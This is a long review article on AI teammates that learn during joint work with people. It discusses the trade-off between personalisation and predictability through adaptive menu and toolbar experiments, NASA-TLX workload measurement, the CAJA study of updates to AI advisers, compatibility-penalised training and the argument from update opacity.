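# Personalisation and predictability in AI teammates that keep learning during a joint task

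## What changes when an AI teammate keeps learning

An AI teammate is an artificial system that works with a person towards a shared goal and acts with some independence. It might be a robot that passes parts to an assembly worker, a partner in a cooperative video game, or a language model that drafts a document with an editor. Many such systems stop learning before developers release them, but others keep learning while they work with people. A robot can adjust the timing of its handovers after an hour with one worker, and a writing assistant can infer an editor's taste from the editor's corrections. This kind of change in behaviour, based on data the system gathers in use, is called online adaptation.

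An AI teammate that keeps learning can adapt to how one person works, so it should suit that person better than a teammate built for the average user. But the person is also learning to predict the teammate, and changes in its behaviour can make those predictions wrong. For example, a worker who knows a robot's timing reaches for a part without looking, then mistimes the reach when the robot changes its timing, even for the better. Whether the improvement outweighs the loss of predictability depends on the task, how fast the system changes, and whether the person can follow the changes.

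*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI by a committee of the US National Academies, sets two conditions for calling a system a "teammate". The system's work and the person's must depend on each other, and the system must have a degree of autonomy. A soldier's map or helmet therefore does not qualify. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the metaphor suggests more than designers can deliver, and prefers terms such as "supertools", which make it clear that the person stays in control. The committee kept the word "teammate" on the grounds that it implies neither human likeness nor equal authority. The label matters little for the problem of learning partners, because once a person's next move depends on what the system does, any change in the system also changes the person's task, whether the system is a menu or a robot.

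### Adapting to one person

Personalisation is adaptation to one particular person rather than to users in general. It aims for a good fit between the system's behaviour and that person's preferences, skills and way of working. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*, divide the process into two steps. The system first learns some feature of its partner that it could not have known beforehand, such as a goal, a level of fatigue or a habit, and then changes its own behaviour in response. The first step assumes that people differ in that feature, and the second assumes that acting on the difference helps.

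Their own experiment shows that the first assumption can hold while the second fails. They recruited 108 people online for a simulated search-and-rescue game in which players had four minutes to save as many victims as possible, following directions from an AI instructor. The directions came at three levels of complexity. The simplest needed no knowledge of the building, and the most complex relied on players remembering which room was which. Every player did one mission with an instructor that stuck to one level and another with an instructor that estimated the player's knowledge and switched levels to match. Players who knew the map poorly felt more engaged with the simplest directions than with the most complex. Yet players rescued no more victims with the adaptive instructor than with the fixed one (p = .92), and they showed no significant preference for it.

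The adaptive instructor often switched between levels of instruction for players who knew the map moderately or well. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the switching distracted these players or led them to ignore the directions. They also acknowledge that the task may have been too easy for the level of instruction to matter. They asked players to rate their engagement, confidence, frustration and confusion, but not to predict the next instruction, so their explanation about switching remains a guess.

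It also matters when the learning takes effect. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works, distinguish adaptation within an episode, across sessions, and over a system's whole lifecycle. From the user's side these are quite different experiences:

- Within a session, the change arrives while the person is acting, with no pause in which to relearn anything.
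- Between sessions, there is a natural break at which the system could announce what has changed, but the person comes back with expectations formed last time.
- When a provider updates the system for everyone, the change may have nothing to do with this user. It can improve the average and still make the system fit one person worse, or undo what that person had learned about its errors.

### What "predictable" can mean

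Predictability is how accurately a person working with a system can foresee what it will do next. An experimenter can measure it by stopping the task and asking for a forecast, or by watching where the person reaches before the robot moves. Perceived predictability is how predictable the person says the system is, usually on a rating scale at the end of a session. Engineers often call a system predictable when it acts the same way in the same situation, but "consistency" is a better name for this because it is a property of the system alone.

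A system can be perfectly consistent and still baffle its users. The standard example is the flight management system of a commercial jet, which follows fixed rules but has left experienced pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. In contrast, a word processor's list of recently opened files is predictable even though its order changes every time the user opens something. Anyone who knows that the latest file goes on top can foresee every change.

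Users' ratings of a system's predictability can also diverge from the accuracy of their forecasts. Suppose a delivery robot has always stopped for a nurse at a corridor crossing, and the nurse rates it as highly predictable. The nurse has also been waving it through, and from this the robot learns to stop yielding. The first time it doesn't yield, the nurse's rating is still high but the forecast is wrong. A user may also give a system a low rating because of one memorable surprise, despite correctly predicting nearly everything else it does.

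An AI teammate that keeps learning may respond differently to the same situation, even if its learning algorithm has no randomness. Such an algorithm repeats itself exactly if both the situation and all the data it has received are the same, but on Tuesday it has a day's more data than it had on Monday. A person can foresee the change only if they can track how the new data affected the system. This is easy with a rule like "latest file on top", but not with a small adjustment to thousands of numerical weights in a neural network.

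### Why joint work needs foresight

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) is the classic statement of the problem. It lists four requirements for people who coordinate on an extended task: they must agree, often tacitly, to work together; be able to predict one another; be able to redirect one another as conditions change; and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share. The case for prediction is that people in closely interdependent work need a fairly accurate idea of what the others will do in order to plan their own actions, and would respond too late if they waited to see each move.

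Klein and colleagues describe two ways in which members of human groups become predictable to each other. Skilled teams build up shared knowledge and their own coordination habits over long experience together. Bureaucracies with high staff turnover lack that experience, so they rely on explicit procedures. An AI teammate that learns from its partner is an attempt to reproduce the skilled team, while one that does not learn during the task is closer to the procedure. However, members of a skilled team can usually tell that a colleague has changed and ask about it, which a person working with an AI may not be able to do.

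An AI teammate must also be able to predict what its human partners need, which is the case for having it learn. The National Academies committee describes a study in which people and a synthetic teammate jointly controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The synthetic teammate could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what information the others would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed the work, and over time they adopted the machine's habits until coordination broke down across the whole team. Learning about its partners is one way for a system to become better at anticipating them.

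"By making agents more adaptable, we might also make them less predictable," Klein and colleagues wrote. They added that operators may hold back from adapting to a system that keeps adapting to them, because the changes confuse them. This was a warning, not an experimental finding. They also wanted agents to conform to operators' needs, rather than the reverse, to reduce the time and effort that coordination takes. They did not say how much predictability to give up for adaptability, or vice versa, but they did suggest ways to reduce the conflict. An agent can make its changes and upcoming actions obvious, much as a driver rushing to hospital turns on the hazard lights to warn others that the usual rules don't apply. Explicit limits on what an agent may do also make at least that part of its behaviour easier to predict.

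Eighteen years later the National Academies committee took much the same view. It judged that human-AI teams will outperform people or AI working alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make good decisions using its input and control it in time. The committee also cited a review by Gloria Calhoun of studies comparing adaptive automation, in which the system decides how much of the task to take over, with adaptable automation, in which the person decides and so can prepare for the switch. The studies generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference, but they are few, and busy operators may have no time to make the change themselves. These systems shift tasks between person and machine and need not learn anything, so the result is only suggestive for AI teammates that learn.

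### Mental models and the work of keeping them current

A person predicts a partner's behaviour using a mental model, which is a set of working beliefs about what the system does and when it fails. Under the definition the committee borrows from William Rouse and Nancy Morris, a mental model lets someone describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing now, and predict what it will do.

What a user learns about an AI teammate stays true if the teammate is fixed, but goes out of date if it keeps learning. When a learning teammate does something surprising, the user has to work out whether the behaviour is new or just one they hadn't seen before, because the two call for different responses. For this reason, the National Academies committee expects it to become harder to train people to hold accurate mental models of their AI teammates. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some, including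 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, argue that people will need displays that show the system's state in real time, because their mental models will lag behind it. Others reply that people under time pressure cannot study a display, so explanations have to come in briefings before the task or reviews after it. The committee left the question open.

All this updating takes mental effort, or cognitive load. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. The person rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, and the experimenter converts the person's mark to a score from 0 to 100. The original procedure in the NASA manual then weights the scales, because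 different tasks load people in different ways. The person compares the scales in all 15 possible pairs, each time picking the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

Suppose someone rates mental demand 70 (weight 5), frustration 60 (weight 4), effort 50 (weight 3), time pressure 40 (weight 2), performance 30 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). A high performance rating means poor performance. The weighted sum is 850, and dividing it by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 57. A plain average of the six ratings would give 43. This gap is a reason to check which version each study used before comparing their scores.

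In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) examined the questionnaire's use in human–computer interaction and found no agreed definition of the mental workload it is supposed to measure. They also compared it experimentally with a rival questionnaire on a typical computer task, and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing or that either was sensitive to differences that matter to researchers in the field. They advise caution in using it. In a study of a learning partner, an unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the learning placed no extra burden on the user. A higher score is also ambiguous, since it could reflect the effort of keeping up with the system or simple annoyance, so the questionnaire's separate scales are worth checking.

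### An invented example

A made-up example shows how an AI teammate that suits its user better can produce worse results. Suppose a step in a joint task succeeds only if the teammate's action suits the user and the user foresaw it. Suppose also that these two events are independent, so the chance of success is the product of their probabilities.

| Invented partner | Action suits the user | User foresees the action | Step succeeds |
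|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75% | 95% | 71% |
| Learning | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Learning, after the user catches up | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The learning partner suits the user far more often than the fixed partner does, but it succeeds on about eight fewer steps in a hundred. It would match the fixed partner if the user could foresee about 79% of its actions (0.7125 divided by 0.90). Better fit alone would not be enough, because if the user foresaw only 70% of its actions, even a partner whose every action suited the user would succeed on only 70% of steps, just short of the fixed partner's 71.25%.

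Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a user can more easily foresee actions they would have chosen themselves. With these figures, however, the assumption does not affect the ranking. Even if every action the user foresaw also suited them, the learning partner would reach at most 70%, which is the lowest the fixed partner could reach.

A harsher assumption is that a suitable but unforeseen action has no value. This is roughly right for a robot handing over a heavy part, but quite wrong for an assistant suggesting the next sentence of an email, which the user can take their time to read and accept. If such an action keeps about 35% of its value, the two partners do equally well, and above that the learning partner does better.

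In the last row of the table, the system has settled, the user has caught up, and the learning partner is ahead by nearly ten steps in a hundred. At that rate, it would take about 85 settled steps to make up for the losses from a hundred unsettled ones. A short session may end before then, and some pairs may never settle because the person is changing too. In this process, called co-adaptation, the person and system each change in response to the other over the same period, and they can overshoot as they keep reacting to each other.

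### How much evidence there is

Real measurements of this kind are scarce. Of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review, 23 involve no adaptation by anyone. In 12 the person adapts to the AI, in 8 the AI adapts to the person, and in 7 both adapt. Only 11 of the 50 follow the interaction beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover the range of mechanisms and did not try to collect everything, so these figures are only a rough guide to the balance of the field. The reviewers also found that authors who propose a way for a system to adapt rarely specify how to check an update before it goes live or withdraw it afterwards.

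*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review that searched for two-way adaptation, found more of it. The review started from 373 database records and tabulated 77 reports, more than half of them from the previous four years. Many of the experiments are small. One, on a marble-maze game, had two participants, and several others had seven or ten, though a study of a robot and a person adapting to each other had 170. Authors also use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and "co" sometimes means "mutual" and sometimes only "collaborative", so it is hard to tell from a title whether both sides learned. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with artificial agents, likewise calls the research fragmented and adaptability neglected.

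The shortage of long studies is probably the more serious gap. A study of a single episode can record the confusion that follows a change in the system, but it may well end before the user has adapted, so it will tend to make learning partners look worse than they would after a month. It can also make them look better by missing slow changes in the user, such as the loss of skills that the AI has taken over.

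## Adaptive menus, tested for accuracy and predictability

Long before language models, researchers measured how people cope with self-adjusting software, often using menus. A program can rearrange a menu after every selection, and an experimenter can time each selection to a fraction of a second. Unlike a teammate, a menu does nothing until somebody clicks on it, but its designers face a choice that designers of learning partners also face. They can use a simple rule that users can follow in their heads, or a more sophisticated one that predicts users' needs more accurately.

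### Menus that rearrange themselves

Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, had 63 people complete 24 tasks, half with a menu in a fixed order and half with one that kept the most frequently selected items at the top. People who started with the changing menu were significantly slower than those who started with the fixed one. The difference disappeared in the second set of tasks, but 81% of participants preferred the fixed menu.

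Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, had more success by changing the menu only once. They logged the fonts that people chose on Macintosh computers at the University of Maryland and NASA for four weeks. Then they moved the few most popular fonts to a separate section at the top of the menu and left the menu unchanged for five weeks. Average selection times fell by 17% to 58%, depending on the site and the program. In a controlled experiment with 36 people, the split menu was significantly faster than an alphabetical one only when the popular items would otherwise have been near the bottom.

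In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere compared an adaptive menu with a fixed split menu and one that users could customise. The adaptive menu's top section could change after every selection. It held four items, two chosen mainly for recent use and two for frequent use. Each of 27 students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu. On the second run, they took about 8% longer with the adaptive menu than with the fixed one (332 seconds on average, compared with 307). Six students complained that the adaptive menu's inconsistency made it frustrating.

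The fixed menu had an unfair advantage, however, because the experimenters knew which items people would need most and had put those at the top. A better comparison is the first run with the customisable menu, which was still an ordinary menu because nobody had customised it yet. That run took 411 seconds, against 354 with the adaptive menu. Findlater and McGrenere did not test this difference for significance, but it suggests that the adaptive menu was faster than an ordinary menu, though slower than an ideal one.

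Fifteen of the 27 participants liked the customisable menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the fixed one. The 22 people who customised their menus sensibly were as fast with them as with the ideal fixed menu. But customising took an average of 142 seconds, several times longer than the time it saved over the adaptive menu in the next 200 selections. Most of those who didn't customise had used the customisable menu first, before they could learn from the other two the benefit of having popular items at the top.

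### How a toolbar predicts the next command

In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) added a toolbar to Microsoft Word that held copies of up to eight buttons. They tried two rules for choosing the buttons. One picked the most recently used commands, and the other picked those used most often in roughly the last 20 interactions. Neither rule requires machine learning in the modern sense, but both adapt to one person during use.

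The accuracy of such a toolbar is the percentage of times that it contains the button the user needs next. This is a narrow kind of fit, and it depends on the user's habits as well as on the rule. If someone keeps repeating the same eight commands in the same order, then after the first round an eight-button toolbar of recent commands will always contain the next one. With a ninth command in the cycle, the toolbar is still completely predictable but useless, because the command the user needs next is always the one that has just dropped off.

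Experimenters can therefore vary a toolbar's accuracy without changing its rule, by changing the order in which they ask for buttons. To make the toolbar unpredictable, they can replace the rule with random updates. If they plan those updates in advance, the toolbar will still contain the needed button as often as they want.

### The 2008 experiment

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, varied accuracy and predictability separately. Their 23 participants were aged 21 to 44 and were all intermediate to expert users of office software. Each participant tried four versions of an adaptive toolbar, which combined two levels of accuracy (50% and 70%) with two ways of choosing buttons (most recently used and random). The researchers meant the random method to represent the worst case of an algorithm that users cannot understand.

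In a deliberately dull task, participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click that button, 60 times for each version. Every target had a fixed place in a pop-up menu, one level deep. Sometimes a copy also appeared on the adaptive toolbar, which was far enough away that people had to look over to check. The toolbar always showed eight buttons and replaced at most one after each selection.

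| Toolbar | Time for the set | Used when it held the target | Rated predictable (1–7) | Felt in control (1–7) | Frustrating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 s | 69% | 2.41 | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 s | 89% | 3.00 | 4.27 | 2.55 |
| Most recent, 50% accurate | 199 s | 73% | 3.82 | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Most recent, 70% accurate | 177 s | 84% | 4.43 | 5.05 | 2.73 |

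Raising the accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the average time by about 10%, partly because more targets had a shortcut. Participants also took an available shortcut more often, 86% of the time instead of 71%. Multiplying these rates by the accuracy gives the share of all selections made from the toolbar, which was about 35% at the lower accuracy and 60% at the higher. If participants had kept taking available shortcuts at the lower rate, the second figure would have been about 50%. Predictability had no significant effect on time or use.

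Greater accuracy and greater predictability each raised satisfaction when the researchers combined all eight rating questions. Participants found the more accurate toolbar more useful, less frustrating and better for their efficiency. With the most-recent rule, they found the toolbar more predictable and felt they knew better when it would have what they needed. Either improvement made them feel more in control. However, neither had a significant effect on the single question about overall satisfaction after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

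Gajos and his co-authors expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use, so they compared the predictable toolbar at 50% accuracy with the random one at 70%. Participants finished sooner with the random toolbar, used its shortcuts more, and found it more useful and less frustrating, even though they rated it less predictable. Many assumed that the random updates were meant to anticipate what they needed.

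These ratings measure perceived predictability. The researchers didn't ask for forecasts during the task because asking could have changed how people performed. The closest thing to a behavioural measure comes from 16 participants who did extra tasks with an eye tracker. They looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the target there 41% of the time with random updates, and 34% with the most-recent rule. Someone who always checked the toolbar first would have failed about 40% of the time. People seem to have made slightly fewer unsuccessful checks with the predictable rule, but the sample was small and the difference didn't show up in their overall times.

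The ranking may not be reliable, because a rise of 20 percentage points in accuracy and a switch from random updates to a simple rule can't be compared on a common scale. A cleverer algorithm might also gain only five points. Gajos and Weld (2008), in *Usable AI*, concluded that machine learning justifies its opacity only if it performs much better than simpler methods. People also used each version of the toolbar for less than five minutes, which is too short to form habits that a change could disrupt.

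### Copying a button or moving it

In their 2006 study, Gajos and colleagues varied what happened to the rest of the screen when the system promoted a button. Their Split Interface copied the button to the extra toolbar and left everything else in place. Their Moving Interface moved the button from its pop-up menu to the main toolbar, which shifted the other toolbar buttons and the items left in the menu. A third version highlighted promoted buttons in magenta, which participants found distracting.

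Twenty-six people used these interfaces to edit flowcharts, tables and posters. They rated the Split Interface significantly higher than an unchanging interface, but rated the Moving Interface no higher than the unchanging one. Task times varied too much to show whether any design was faster. Some people liked the Moving Interface because promoted buttons appeared near their old places, where people came across them without searching. Others were disoriented when buttons disappeared from a menu or the remaining ones moved.

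To get cleaner timings, the researchers then had eight colleagues find and click buttons as fast as they could. They chose sequences of targets that made the most-recent rule either 30% or 70% accurate. Both adaptive designs were faster at 70% accuracy than at 30%. Overall, the Split Interface was significantly faster than the unchanging interface (p = .003), while the Moving Interface's advantage was just short of significant (p = .073). Even some of the participants who liked the Moving Interface best complained about buttons shifting. Participants' complaint about the Split Interface was that they had to look in two places.

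The 2006 study is weaker evidence for the Split Interface than later accounts suggest. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, cite it as showing that people work faster when an interface copies items rather than moving them, and that they prefer copying. But the two designs did not differ significantly in speed or satisfaction ratings, although people ranked the Split Interface first. Findlater and Gajos also point out that the study used different sequences for the two accuracy levels, which may have changed more than accuracy.

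### Keeping the changes in one place

This work led to the design principle of confining changes to one clearly marked area, so that what the user has learned about the rest of the interface stays true. The user can also ignore the marked area, which Findlater and Gajos call "elective" adaptation. Adaptation is mandatory in a menu that reorders itself, because even users who don't want it have to find items in their new places.

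Earlier studies give this some support. Gajos and colleagues compared two experiments on large menus that restructured themselves. One gave people 30 selections and found a benefit. The other gave them 100, and the benefit in the first 30 had vanished or reversed by the last 30, probably because participants had begun to learn where things were and the restructuring now disrupted that knowledge. Gajos and colleagues also suspected that split menus did well in 1994 and badly in 2004 because the later ones changed much more often. That comparison is shaky, since the 1994 menus were tested against ordinary menus and the 2004 ones against an ideal arrangement, which is harder to beat.

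Checking a reserved area still takes attention. Gajos and Chauncey (2017), in *The Influence of Personality Traits and Cognitive Load*, tested whether people would stop checking it when they had other things on their minds. They had 16,373 online volunteers use a split interface while remembering up to six letters and numbers. People took 80.8% of the available shortcuts when they had nothing to remember and 78.9% when they had six symbols to remember. Personality made more difference. People who least enjoyed demanding mental activity took 70.6%, compared with 81.6% for those who enjoyed it most. The researchers did not report whether remembering the symbols made anyone slower.

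Menus that accurately predict what people need now can also make later tasks harder. Findlater and Gajos describe experiments in which highly accurate split menus left people less aware of the features they weren't using, and worse at new tasks that required those features.

Language models can now redraw a whole interface at every request, which leaves much less of it fixed. In *Maru*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use such a system to explore careers or degree courses and to plan a picnic. When the model received only a log of what the user had done, users approved 71% of its interfaces in the first half of a session and 33% in the second. When it also carried over explicit rules about how the user grouped, ordered and named things, approval fell from 74% to 61%. But the system could keep applying rules that were no longer useful. One person who had moved on to looking for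 research labs kept getting interfaces organised around housing costs.

*Living Dashboards* (An, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) divided changes by how serious they were rather than where they happened. Its system shrank and faded charts that the user neglected, but asked before adding or removing one. Participants found the fading helpful when studying a single chart and frustrating when comparing several. The study had only 12 participants, and the comparison system also lacked AI help with creating charts, so the adaptive system's better scores could have come from the adaptation or from the AI help.

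### When a wrong guess costs more than a glance

When a toolbar predicts the wrong button, the user loses the time it takes to glance to the side, and the button they want is still in its usual place. A correct prediction is nearly as useful when the user didn't expect it, because they can see the button and click it. These conditions strongly favour accuracy, and they probably explain much of why it mattered more than predictability in 2008.

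Conditions are already worse in mixed reality, which places digital content in the user's view of the real world. Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say It or Grab It?* that mixed reality has no fixed screen, and that a badly placed panel can hide what someone is working on or force them to stop. They had 24 people control where panels went by speech, by hand, or with both. People rated the combination highest, and often revised a spoken command after seeing its result.

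Menu users can look at a suggestion before deciding whether to click it, but a partner that acts on its own doesn't give people that chance. If a robot swings a part towards a worker who expected it to wait, the worker can't simply ignore the movement. One possible answer, as with menus, is to give the person control over the partner's behaviour. Another is to limit the learning to one aspect of the robot's behaviour. For example, it could learn which part the worker will want next, but always move at the same speed and stop at the same handover point. The worker might still get the wrong part, but would know where to reach for it.

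## Updates to an AI adviser that its user has learned to read

An AI adviser's wrong answer about a diagnosis or a loan, unlike a poor menu suggestion, may look exactly like a right one. Users therefore have to rely on what they have learned about which cases the adviser tends to get wrong, and an update can make that knowledge outdated.

Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* describes a doctor whose diagnostic model is 95% accurate and has been most helpful to the doctor with older patients. An update raises the accuracy to 98% but, without the doctor knowing, introduces new mistakes on older patients. The model now makes fewer mistakes, but the doctor may miss more of them because there seems to be no reason to start double-checking the cases where it used to be reliable.

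### The CAJA experiment

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens with real people in an experiment described in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They built a web game called CAJA and hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to play it. Players see box-like objects on an assembly line and decide whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. Players can accept it, which earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, or they can choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Choosing "compute" represents doing the job oneself, which takes time but gives a perfect result.

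The game sets the correct answers at random, so players cannot learn to judge the objects themselves and can only learn when to trust Marvin. At first Marvin is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes follow a rule about features that players can see. For example, it might be wrong about blue squares. Players have to discover the rule to make money. If they accept every recommendation, they break even on average, because four gains of 4 cents cancel one loss of 16.

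Each game had 150 rounds. At the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. In one group, the rule behind the errors stayed the same. Another group received a compatible update, which removed some errors and added none. For example, if Marvin used to err on blue squares, it might now err only on small blue squares. The remaining group received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

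Compatible updates improved the team's performance. After the incompatible update, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance dropped when Marvin began making errors in different cases, then levelled off as they learned the new rule.

CAJA shows that a more accurate adviser can make a team worse, but not how often this happens. Players can judge Marvin's advice only by what they know of its errors, whereas a doctor may notice that a diagnosis looks odd. The incompatible update also replaced a rule about two features with a rule about three, and Bansal and colleagues found that people learn rules with fewer features more easily. Some of the loss may therefore have occurred because the new rule was harder to learn, not just because it was new.

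### Counting the answers that an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. A score of 100% means the update introduced no new errors.

Suppose the old adviser is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, including 70 of the original 80. The compatibility score is 70 divided by 80, or 87.5%. The new adviser has corrected all 20 old mistakes but made 10 new ones, all on cases where the user had learned to trust the adviser. The table shows what a user would earn on these cases at CAJA's rates if they accept the answers they trust and compute the rest.

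| Adviser | User trusts the original 80 cases | User knows where the new adviser errs |
|---|---|---|
| Old, right on 80 | $3.20 | – |
| New, right on 90, including 70 of the 80 | $1.20 | $3.60 |
| New, right on 90, including all 80 | $3.20 | $3.60 |

With the incompatible adviser, users who stick to what they know earn $1.20 per hundred cases, less than the $2.00 they would earn by accepting every recommendation. That is $2.00 less than they earned with the old adviser. Once they have learned where the new errors are, they earn 40 cents more per hundred cases than they did with the old adviser, so they need 500 cases to make up for each hundred they handled before learning this. With the compatible adviser, they lose nothing even if they never notice the update.

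A score of 87.5% is the lowest possible for these two accuracies, even though it sounds high. The new adviser makes only ten mistakes, and all ten fall on cases that the old one got right. Judging a compatibility score therefore makes little sense without knowing how accurate both models are.

The score also counts every correct answer the old model gave, whether or not users relied on it. Bansal and colleagues define a narrower standard, local compatibility, which covers only the cases where a particular user trusted the model. They point out that a developer with many users may be unable to track what each one trusts. Tracking trust could be easier for an AI teammate that adapts to one person, because it can record which of its recommendations that person accepts.

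### Penalising new errors in training

Ordinary training does not take the old model into account, so the new one can make different mistakes. To measure the effect, Bansal and colleagues trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. They used data on whether convicts reoffended, whether borrowers failed to repay and whether hospital patients died. For each task they tried both logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network. They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

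| Task and model | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Hospital deaths, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Hospital deaths, neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

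Every new model performed better than the old one, yet got at least 24% of the old one's correct cases wrong. The 40% figure is puzzling because it means the new model failed on 60% of the cases the old one got right. Such a model can be right more often overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. The performance figures measure how well a model ranks patients, not its share of correct answers, so this model may have become better at ranking while giving fewer correct answers.

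The proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

*new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance*

The dissonance is the ordinary loss computed only on examples that the old model got right. The developer chooses its weight, λ. The old model has no influence when λ is zero, and when λ is one, an example that the old model got right counts twice as much as one it got wrong.

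For logistic regression, the researchers plotted performance against compatibility as they raised λ. On all three datasets, the curves were fairly flat in the first half, so developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance. After that, more compatibility made performance noticeably worse. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well on all three datasets, probably because the old model's probabilities were not very reliable. The tests were simulations without users, so they did not show how much the steepness of the curve would matter to a doctor or a lender.

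### The argument from update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updates create a problem of their own, which he calls update opacity. It arises when experts who inspect a model cannot tell why it now gives one output for a certain input when an earlier version gave another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers have to update models, because a model gets worse as the world drifts away from the data it learned from.
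2. Updates can change a model's answers in unexpected ways. Even the order of the training examples can make a substantial difference. A doctor might enter identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses.
3. The newer answer is not always the better one, so the doctor has to decide which to believe.
4. Users decide when to rely on a model using a mental model built from experience, and the update has made part of it wrong.
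5. Users cannot see why the answer changed. Existing explanation tools don't help, because they describe only how the current version works.

Hatherley concludes that update opacity can slow users' adjustment to a new version and lead to avoidable mistakes in the meantime. Tired users may also defer to the new version just because it is new.

CAJA supports the fourth premise, but the claim that opacity slows people down is a conjecture. CAJA's players adjusted by learning where Marvin now failed, without needing to know why. An explanation may help most where errors are too rare or too scattered for people to spot the pattern.

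Hatherley acknowledges that human experts also change their minds without explanation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment changed so often that many doctors became confused and distrustful. But he argues that people can question a human expert, that small changes in what an expert knows rarely transform their advice, and that one model can affect millions of decisions. The first point is weaker for language models because users can question them too, although a model's account of why it changed may not be accurate.

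Another objection is that users recover. Hatherley accepts this but points out that they can do harm in the meantime. Recovery can also be incomplete. In the betting experiment of *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people who saw an AI give a run of confident wrong answers became worse at judging when it was right. They began to improve again about 25 examples later, but still bet less on its answers, which reduced the team's earnings.

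Perhaps developers could tell users what has changed, since users seem to have trouble noticing it themselves. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people searched for matches to American Civil War portraits with one of two face-recognition models, assigned at random for each search. The newer model returned 20 candidates on average and the older one 378, and the interface displayed the number, but participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search with only 49% accuracy. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and 62% of the cases where there wasn't. The portrait usually changed between searches too, which made the comparison harder, but the material also changes from one task to the next in most real work.

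Hatherley doubts that release notes would solve the problem. Developers often neglect documentation, and a note about average accuracy or known biases is too general to help with the case in front of the user. If a model changes every other day, nobody can keep the notes up to date, and reading them adds to the user's workload.

Showing people the change may work better. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent that collected balls in a simple grid world, and analysed data from 280 of them. After each of five rounds, the system used the corrections to pick a new policy, the rule by which the agent chose its moves. Some participants watched the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had given the corrections. When the update made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly between the two only 42.0% of the time. Other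 participants watched the agents on the board where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Participants who saw the original board felt they could see better how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they were worse at rejecting harmful updates. Finding the board where scores differ most requires a known scoring rule, which an AI teammate still learning someone's preferences would not have.

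An adviser that is never updated gets worse if a hospital replaces its records software, or if publicity about a celebrity's illness brings in different patients. A strong compatibility penalty makes this harder to fix, because it holds the new model closer to the old one. The score also requires known right answers, and medicine has no agreed test for some conditions, such as sepsis. For high-stakes decisions, Hatherley leans towards simpler models whose reasoning people can follow, and disputes the common view that they must be less accurate. As with the "most recent" toolbar, users who can read the rule don't have to rediscover it from the model's mistakes after an update.

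### Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

Software engineers can use shadow testing to catch a bad update before it does much damage. The new version receives the same inputs as the live one, and developers compare their outputs, but users see only the live version's. Shadow testing suits an adviser better than a robot, because a robot's next situation depends on what it just did and on how the worker reacted. A shadow test cannot show how the worker would have reacted to a move the robot never made.

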